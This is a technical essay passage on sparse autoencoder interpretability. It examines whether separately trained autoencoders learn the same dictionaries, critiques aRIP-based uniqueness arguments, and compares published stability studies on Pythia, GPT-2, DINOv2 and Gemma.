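$$z^{(i)}=\mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\big(Qz^{(i-1)}+W(y-b)\big),\qquad z^{(0)}=0.$$

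The learned matrix $Q$ lets each latent's value depend on which others were active in the previous round. The encoder can therefore subtract interference, which a one-step encoder can't do.

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement by training several copies of each autoencoder from different random seeds and matching the atoms of each pair of copies one to one. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine similarity of the matched atoms. Support overlap is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either. They also computed codes for each learned dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit, to test how well the dictionary works without its own encoder.

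### Agreement on synthetic data

The synthetic data have 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active and no noise. In the independent case the atoms are random unit vectors, and in the mixture case they come in clusters and overlap more. The aRIP score in the table is an average measure of overlap between atoms, and lower is better.

| Data | Autoencoder | Squared error | aRIP score | Support overlap | Overlap with matching pursuit | Dictionary similarity |
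|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| Independent | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| Independent | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Independent | Multistep iSAE | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mixture | TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
| Mixture | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
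| Mixture | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| Mixture | Multistep iSAE | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.932 |

An earlier section mentioned the multistep version's dictionary similarity of 0.999 with independent atoms. Its runs also activate almost exactly the same latents.

TopK does poorly partly because of how the test is designed. The true coefficients can be negative, so an autoencoder with nonnegative codes would need 8,192 latents to represent both signs of every atom, but it has only 4,096. The improvement from TopK to AbsTopK therefore doesn't show that signed codes are better in general.

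In the AbsTopK results, matching pursuit with the learned atoms gives a support overlap of 0.914, while the autoencoder's own one-step encoder gives 0.487. The atoms are already fairly consistent, but the encoder can't make full use of them.

The overlap penalty has almost no effect with independent atoms, which barely overlap anyway. It helps somewhat in the mixture case. But the multistep version has the worst aRIP score and the best agreement, so agreement doesn't require a good aRIP score.

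### Agreement on real activations

Nelson and colleagues used the same dimensions, number of latents and $k$ for activations from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, a vision model.

| Model | Autoencoder | Squared error | aRIP score | Support overlap | Overlap with matching pursuit | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
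| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | Multistep iSAE | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 | Multistep iSAE | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

On Pythia, two TopK runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents for a typical input. AbsTopK raises this to 31, but the multistep version shares only about 22, even though it has the lowest reconstruction error.

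The dictionary similarity of 0.813 for TopK is an average and corresponds to an angle of about 36°. All the atoms could have moved by roughly that much between runs, or four fifths of them could have matched exactly while the rest were unrelated. These two cases would have very different consequences for anyone interpreting a particular latent.

According to the paper's abstract, iSAE has lower reconstruction error and better stability than TopK. On real activations, neither the one-step nor the multistep version clearly has both. The one-step version is more stable but reconstructs worse, while the multistep version reconstructs better but has lower support overlap and dictionary similarity. On Pythia, however, the difference between two multistep codes is about 30% of a typical code's length, compared with 49% for TopK, so the multistep runs may agree on the strongest latents and disagree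 mainly on weaker ones.

AbsTopK also reconstructs slightly worse than TopK on both models, but Zhu and colleagues found that it reconstructed better on four language models. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training could explain the conflicting results.

They attribute the multistep version's disagreement mainly to optimisation, and also mention that 4,096 latents may be too few. Another possibility is that real activations have many sparse descriptions that fit almost equally well. Matching pursuit gives some evidence for this. On the independent synthetic data it agreed between runs at least as well as the autoencoders' encoders did, but on real activations it agreed less well in every case. If each input had one clearly best code, small differences between dictionaries shouldn't change the support so much. We can't tell from the average results which explanation is right.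 Comparing the losses of runs with different dictionaries would help, because bad optimisation would usually leave some runs worse than others.

More agreement also didn't make the autoencoders more useful on a standard benchmark. AbsTopK was the most consistent on Pythia but came last on three of the four measures, two of them by tiny margins.

### What the aRIP score can show

Nelson and colleagues say that the learned dictionaries satisfy aRIP in practice. Their evidence is the aRIP score, which for a set $S$ of atoms is

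$$\frac1{|S|}\sum_i(\lambda_i-1)^2,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A_S^{\top}A_S$. This equals $|S|-1$ times the average squared inner product between different atoms in the set. But aRIP depends on the most extreme eigenvalue, and an average can hide it.

If one eigenvalue is zero, the 80 atoms are linearly dependent and the condition fails, yet the score rises by only about $1/80=0.0125$. The iSAE score of 0.114 on Pythia is therefore consistent with eight separate linear dependencies among the atoms.

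Random atoms score about $79/768=0.103$, and an ordinary random set satisfies the condition with $\delta$ around 0.75. A well-behaved set and a badly dependent one can therefore have nearly the same score. The score would have to be below $1/79\approx0.013$ to guarantee $\delta<1$ for a set of 80 atoms, but the lowest average in the two tables is 0.095.

Another problem is that the sets tested differ from those in the definition of aRIP, which uses the union of two observed supports. To save computation, Nelson and colleagues take, for each input, the 80 latents with the largest absolute values before sparsification, meaning the 40 active ones and the next 40. This is a sensible way to look for overlapping atoms, but those next 40 may never be active together. The published score also averages over inputs, which could hide a few very bad sets.

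The score does show that, on Pythia, the penalty reduced the typical overlap between competing atoms to little more than that of random vectors. To test aRIP itself, one could sample pairs of inputs and record the smallest and largest eigenvalues for the union of each pair's active atoms. This takes little compute for 80 atoms, and although sampling can't prove that the condition always holds, it could easily find violations.

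### How far the errors are from the limit

The theorem also requires a small reconstruction error. Let $\zeta$ be the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by the $k$ well-spread codes, so a larger $\zeta$ means a better spread. The theorem applies only if

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt k\,(\alpha+2)},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2}.$$

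In the most favourable case, the atoms in every union are perpendicular, so $\delta=0$ and $\alpha=1$. Nelson and colleagues scale inputs to length one, so $\zeta$ can't be much more than 1. With $k=40$, the error then has to be below about 0.0066, or 0.7% of an input's length.

The squared errors on Pythia correspond to typical errors of around 0.4, about 60 times the theorem's limit. Even the multistep autoencoder on independent synthetic data has a typical error of about 0.03, roughly five times the limit. Its runs still agree almost perfectly, so runs can agree well outside the range the theorem covers.

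The value of $\zeta$ that the proof guarantees is far smaller, because the pigeonhole argument allows for $3\times10^{96}$ supports in the second autoencoder. At this size, the paper's formula for $\zeta$ gives a permitted error of less than $10^{-3900}$. The bound is this small because the argument is pessimistic, not because agreement needs that much precision. Even so, a bound this small means that the theorem describes a limit as the error goes to zero and gives no guarantee for any autoencoder that someone could train.

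### Why a similar synthetic test failed

The multistep autoencoder's success contrasts with the collapse that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found with 5,000 features. The dictionaries are similar in size, but the experiments differ in many other ways.

| | Nelson and colleagues | Barin-Pacela and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 4,096 | 5,000 |
| Active atoms per sample | 40 | 10 |
| Training samples | 82 million | 5,000 |
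| Average uses of each atom | 800,000 | 10 |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative, similar strengths | Between 0 and 1, often weak |
| Comparison | Between runs | With the true dictionary |

The shortage of data, though the most obvious explanation, can't be the only one, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues' autoencoders also did poorly with 100 features when each feature appeared about 10,000 times.

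In the smaller problem, though, the two studies' results agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' TopK autoencoder and, on independent atoms, Nelson and colleagues' AbsTopK autoencoder both learned good atoms but produced poor codes. Each had a one-step encoder suited to the signs of the data, and an iterative solver got much better codes from the same atoms.

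Nelson and colleagues used a better encoder during training, which raised the dictionary similarity from 0.933 to 0.999. This increase supports the earlier suspicion that a weak encoder can degrade the atoms as well as the codes.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues report conflicting results for their TopK dictionary with 5,000 features. Its similarity to the true atoms is 0.2 to 0.35 in the text, but according to a figure caption, TopK stayed above 0.9 at every size. If the caption is right, the failure at that scale was mostly in the encoder.

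Feature strengths probably matter too. Nelson and colleagues drew 4,096 Gaussian numbers for each sample and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, so the weakest active feature is typically about 90% as strong as the average one, and a wide gap separates active from inactive features. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' data, a tenth of the active features have strengths below 0.1, so interference can easily hide them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* also reports a failure on synthetic data with nonnegative codes, which it presents as a gap between actual performance and what is recoverable in principle.

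The supports also differ. All combinations of features are equally likely in Nelson and colleagues' data, so learning which ones occur together would not help an encoder. In a small test with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the encoder. It then recovered the codes almost perfectly for pairs of features that appeared in training, but it coded a new pair as if it were one of the training pairs.

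Features in language occur in patterns, and the multistep encoder's matrix $Q$ has about 17 million entries that can store them. This might explain why the multistep encoder helped on synthetic data but reduced agreement on Pythia, though nobody has tested it. One could test this by training the multistep autoencoder on 82 million synthetic samples, introducing weak features, nonnegative codes and correlated supports one at a time, and comparing the learned atoms with the true ones at each stage.

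## Whether separately trained autoencoders agree, and which uses depend on it

Nelson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M and found an average dictionary similarity of 0.81 between runs. In similar tests, researchers have reported as few as 30% of features in common and average similarities as high as 0.93. These results differ partly because the researchers measured different things and partly because they trained different autoencoders.

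### Retraining with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. To compare two runs, they paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They matched the encoder weights and the decoder atoms separately. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

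Two separately trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents each, on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Most latents were paired with either a close counterpart or an unrelated latent. Many latents without a close counterpart were still interpretable. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its assigned partner in the other run fired on fragments of words. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

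In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Many atoms reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

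They then found that removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. So the autoencoders disagree mostly about latents that individually contribute little. This disagreement is less of a concern if the goal is to summarise most of the activation than if it is to find a rare feature.

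Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic results of these seed studies in *Position*. They matched atoms one to one and found a mean absolute cosine similarity of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. They tried several training settings for each type of autoencoder and kept the most consistent, so 0.80 shows what is achievable, and a typical autoencoder might score lower.

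### Atoms made from the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, try to make runs agree by restricting where the atoms can lie. Each atom is a weighted average of points $c_i$ from the data:

$$a_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,c_i,\qquad w_{ji}\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_{ji}=1.$$

This keeps the atoms inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every data point. The $c_i$ are 32,000 cluster centres, which stay fixed while training adjusts the weights. A relaxed version adds a small learned correction to each atom. On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average similarity between runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The relaxed version reconstructed the data almost as well, explaining 89.3% of the variance instead of 89.5%.

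It isn't clear that the constraint causes the agreement. Fel and colleagues standardised the activations first. If that included subtracting the mean of each coordinate, zero lies inside the convex hull of the activations, and the hull contains a short vector in every direction. The constraint then limits only the length of the atoms, and larger coefficients can make up for that. Some of the agreement may instead come from initialisation. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at its own cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start with the same atoms.

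The archetypal atoms are also concentrated in fewer directions. Their stable rank, a measure of how many directions a dictionary uses, is 5.9, compared with 142 for TopK. Under the usual definition, one direction accounts for 17% of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Atoms that share a large component score as fairly similar even if they are otherwise unrelated, so the baseline similarity is higher.

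A test with known objects gives better evidence that the method finds something real. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained autoencoders with one latent per object. They measured how accurately the best single latent for each object indicated whether that object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder averaged 94% and TopK averaged 81%. The improvement over TopK is substantial because always answering "absent" would already score between 56% and 80%, depending on the set.

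### Why the figures differ

| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | Share of latents matched in encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,000 | Share of latents matched in encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a similar atom | 75% |
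| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average similarity of matched atoms | 0.80 |
| Fel and colleagues, TopK | DINOv2 | 2,000 | Average similarity of matched atoms | 0.54 |
| Fel and colleagues, archetypal | DINOv2 | 2,000 | Average similarity of matched atoms | 0.93 |

An average similarity isn't comparable with a percentage of shared latents. Two dictionaries of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0.15 after matching, but would share no latents at a threshold of 0.7. If 42% of latents had a similarity of 0.95 to their matches and the rest had 0.3, the average would be 0.57, which sounds like more agreement than 42%.

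The choice of measure can't explain the whole difference, though. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of matched pairs had a similarity of at least 0.58, so those runs probably agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's by any measure. Song and colleagues' autoencoders also had half as many latents. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training.

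Common features are more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the average similarity was 0.96 for latents that fired more than about 27,000 times per million tokens, but only 0.51 for those that fired fewer than 2.4 times. The low figure for rare latents probably has more to do with finding the codes, or with ambiguity in the data, than with noise from too few examples. Even a latent that fires 0.1 times per million tokens fires about 50 times in the 500 million training tokens. The earlier estimate, which assumes that the learner knows the correct codes and that the noise is as strong as the feature itself, gives an error of about 0.14 per atom after 50 uses. Two runs with independent errors of that size would still have a similarity of about 0.98.

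When training data is limited, adding more increases agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion. For BatchTopK, the proportion of shared latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. For ReLU, it rose from 28% to 47%. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most latents still didn't match.

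Studies disagree about which architecture learns more consistent features. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with an $L_1$ penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. Fel and colleagues also found more agreement with $L_1$, with scores of 0.71 for $L_1$ and 0.54 for TopK. Song and colleagues found that TopK agreed more. Their $L_1$ autoencoder had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered its average. They also tuned each architecture for consistency, so the ranking may depend as much on the settings as on the architecture.

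### Autoencoders of different sizes

Changing the number of latents is a harder test than changing the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be split into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity using autoencoders on GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents.

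Their test of completeness, called stitching, moves latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one:

1. For each atom in the larger autoencoder, find the most similar atom in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, treat the latent as new and add it to the smaller autoencoder.
3. Otherwise, group the latent with its similar counterparts, and swap the smaller autoencoder's latents in that group for the larger one's.

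Both adding and swapping improved the reconstruction on average. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest atoms in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. This is good evidence that the smaller autoencoder lacked the information rather than just describing it more coarsely.

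To test whether atoms can be broken down into simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder whose data are the atoms of another one. It reconstructed 49,152 atoms from 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per atom. The meta-latents for the Albert Einstein atom included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of an atom's meta-latents picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time.

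Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a complete set of atomic features, so researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They remain uncertain whether canonical units exist.

The stitching result doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, which assume a fixed number of atoms. It shows that 768 latents are too few, but not whether some larger number is right.

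The evidence from meta-SAEs is more ambiguous. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The Einstein direction might also lie near "scientist" and "German" because the concepts are related, even if it isn't composed of them. To find out whether it is, we would have to intervene on the parts and see how the network's behavior changes.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why a larger dictionary might contain composites. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active atoms to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine atoms, one per combination, needs only one. The single atom is exact only if the strengths of the colour and the shape keep a fixed ratio. If they vary independently, blue squares fill part of a plane, which one atom can't cover. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem then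 implies that the six-atom dictionary is essentially unique among dictionaries of that size, given enough samples and suitably independent atoms, because the three pairs that contain "blue" have only "blue" in common. But if every strength is always 1, the six atoms aren't unique, because we could add any vector to all the colour atoms and subtract it from all the shape atoms, and every sum of a colour and a shape would stay the same.

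Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable atoms of different runs lie in similar subspaces, which suggests that the runs represent the same information with different atoms. In a synthetic model built to have this structure, autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual features. On GPT-2, though, the unstable atoms had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in a space of 768 dimensions, and agreement on such a large subspace is much weaker than agreement on a low-dimensional one.

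### What agreement and disagreement show

Ghosh and colleagues list conditions under which two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data must eventually agree. The autoencoders must have the same objective and enough data, training must reach the best solution, and that solution must be unique up to the order of the latents. If two runs disagree, at least one condition has failed, but the network could still have a true dictionary.

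In a synthetic experiment by Song and colleagues, separate training runs disagreed even though each had closely recovered the true features. The data had 80 true features, and each autoencoder had 160 latents. Each run matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The first average counts only the 80 best-matching latents, while the second also includes the surplus latents.

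Based on their synthetic tests, Song and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. The bound can't hold in general, because every run can make the same mistake. With absorption, for example, every run might learn $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ instead of the perpendicular atoms $p$ and $c$. The runs would then agree perfectly, but their average similarity to the true atoms would be 0.85.

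Shared starting weights can also produce agreement. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. Autoencoders trained from different seeds might therefore have agreed less. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders used the same seed, and they suspect this explains another group's success in matching features between layers.

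Agreement is stronger evidence when the runs have less in common. If a TopK autoencoder and an iterative solver with different starting points both find an atom, it is unlikely to be a quirk of the encoder. But both methods favor sparse solutions, so both could learn $p+c$ instead of $c$.

### Correct atoms that never fire

A latent can have exactly the right atom and still fail to respond to the feature. Bal (2026) studied this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations, and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then presented each feature alone, switched off the matched latent and measured the change in the network's output.

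An autoencoder with $k=4$ recovered all 22 features. For two of them, the matched latent never fired in 500 samples, so switching it off did nothing, even though both similarities were above 0.999. With $k=13$, the autoencoder recovered 18 features, and three of their latents never fired. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 77%, but this comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of 22 matched pairs, only one of which met the 0.90 standard.)

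The two failures at $k=4$ occur because features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions and the autoencoder learned one atom for both. Its ReLU lets the latent fire for feature 1 but not for feature 8. Absolute cosine similarity ignores sign, so it counts the atom as a match for both features, whereas signed similarity would count feature 8 as missing. Song and colleagues' measure also ignores sign, so signs need a separate check when it is used on autoencoders with nonnegative codes.

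Adding a negative multiple of the same atom to the activation still switches on feature 8 in the output, so an atom can be excellent for steering a feature even when its latent is useless for detecting it. Across five such opposite pairs, this steering changed the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as the average other feature.

In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven never fired. These matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

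The toy network does use these features, so the failures come from the autoencoder. Conversely, if no later layer uses a feature, removing its atom would leave the output unchanged, even if the atom were unique and stable and its codes were accurate.

### Uses that need a unique dictionary

Calling an atom "the" feature for a concept assumes that another good dictionary would contain it too. A researcher can test this for a single atom by retraining, without settling whether the whole dictionary is unique. An atom that reappears in only half of all runs has about a 3% chance of appearing in all five of five new runs. A handful of retrainings would therefore reveal most unstable atoms, but not an error that every run makes.

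It is a much stronger claim that a dictionary contains all of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so check, for example, that it will never lie. One autoencoder can't supply that list, because 35% of a run's latents were absent from eight other runs. Pooling runs helps, but Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of latents unique to one run fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted better than one that approaches zero. A pool could also contain several alternative descriptions of the same information, so we couldn't count the network's features by counting the pool's latents.

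Comparing circuits across studies is harder than comparing single features. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. If each latent independently has a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, all the latents in a ten-latent circuit reappear only about 6% of the time. If the chance is 42%, they all reappear about once in 6,000 runs. The real odds are probably better, because circuits tend to involve latents that matter to the output, and these are more stable. Still, two studies that report different circuits for the same behaviour may have found the same mechanism and described it with different dictionaries.

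### Uses that researchers can test directly

If adding an atom to a model's activations makes its answers more polite and leaves everything else intact, that result holds even if no other training run would have found the atom. Similarly, a latent that predicts a label on new data is still predictive even if other runs would not have found it.

Ghosh and colleagues' results show that such uses can depend very little on uniqueness. In their tests, the best single latent for a known concept identified it about as accurately after 5 million training tokens as after 500 million, even though only 2% of the BatchTopK latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens.

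Among many latents, some will seem to predict any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations as the originals but carry no extra information about the label. A classifier takes both as input, and a latent passes if its weight exceeds its copy's by a large enough margin. The method sets this margin so that, on average, at most 10% of the latents that pass are false discoveries.

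Of the 512 most active latents in an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, 129 passed this test for the sentiment of film reviews. The 10% guarantee is only approximate here, because Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the latents were Gaussian, and sparse codes are mostly zero. A latent that tracks quotation marks may be real and have nothing to do with sentiment, so the paper goes too far when it describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. The test gives researchers a list of predictors to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model uses them. A different autoencoder could give another list that is just as valid.

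Generating hypotheses requires even less of the dictionary. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that reviews mentioning the ending tend to be negative, the researcher can test that on the reviews themselves, without using the autoencoder.

Direct tests cover only the situations the researcher tries. A latent that detects deception in a test set might miss it in an unfamiliar setting, where the relevant features combine differently. For a latent used as a safety monitor, stability across runs is useful additional evidence, but it can't replace tests in new settings.

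### Consistency or usefulness

Song and colleagues want consistency to be an essential criterion for judging autoencoders. Without it, they argue, other researchers can't replicate a finding about a feature, and researchers must label the features again after every new run. They accept single-run features for exploration. For claims about causes, safety or canonical features, they want researchers to measure stability and say how much is enough.

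Because of this instability, Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition becomes more useful when its parts are stable. That seems right for anyone who wants to build on earlier labels or circuits, but stability matters much less to someone who needs one good steering direction.

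Some researchers who judge autoencoders by usefulness also limit what they should be used for. A 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), is titled *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. This advice supports using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but not to steer towards a concept the researcher can already name. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' classification results fit this advice, since raw activations did about as well as sparse codes.

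Making consistency a target is risky because fixing the seed or starting every run from the same cluster centres raises it without making the atoms more accurate. Song and colleagues choose training settings by consistency, which is safer when the seeds are independent but could still lead them to pick settings that produce the same mistake every time.

More recently, Ghosh and colleagues have advised researchers to check reproducibility whenever they study individual latents, and to use less training data when only overall performance matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds in every case and presenting features as one valid approximate decomposition. It also recommends three intervention tests: whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone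 produces the behaviour, and whether its effects are confined to that concept. A feature that passes all three tests may still not appear in another training run.
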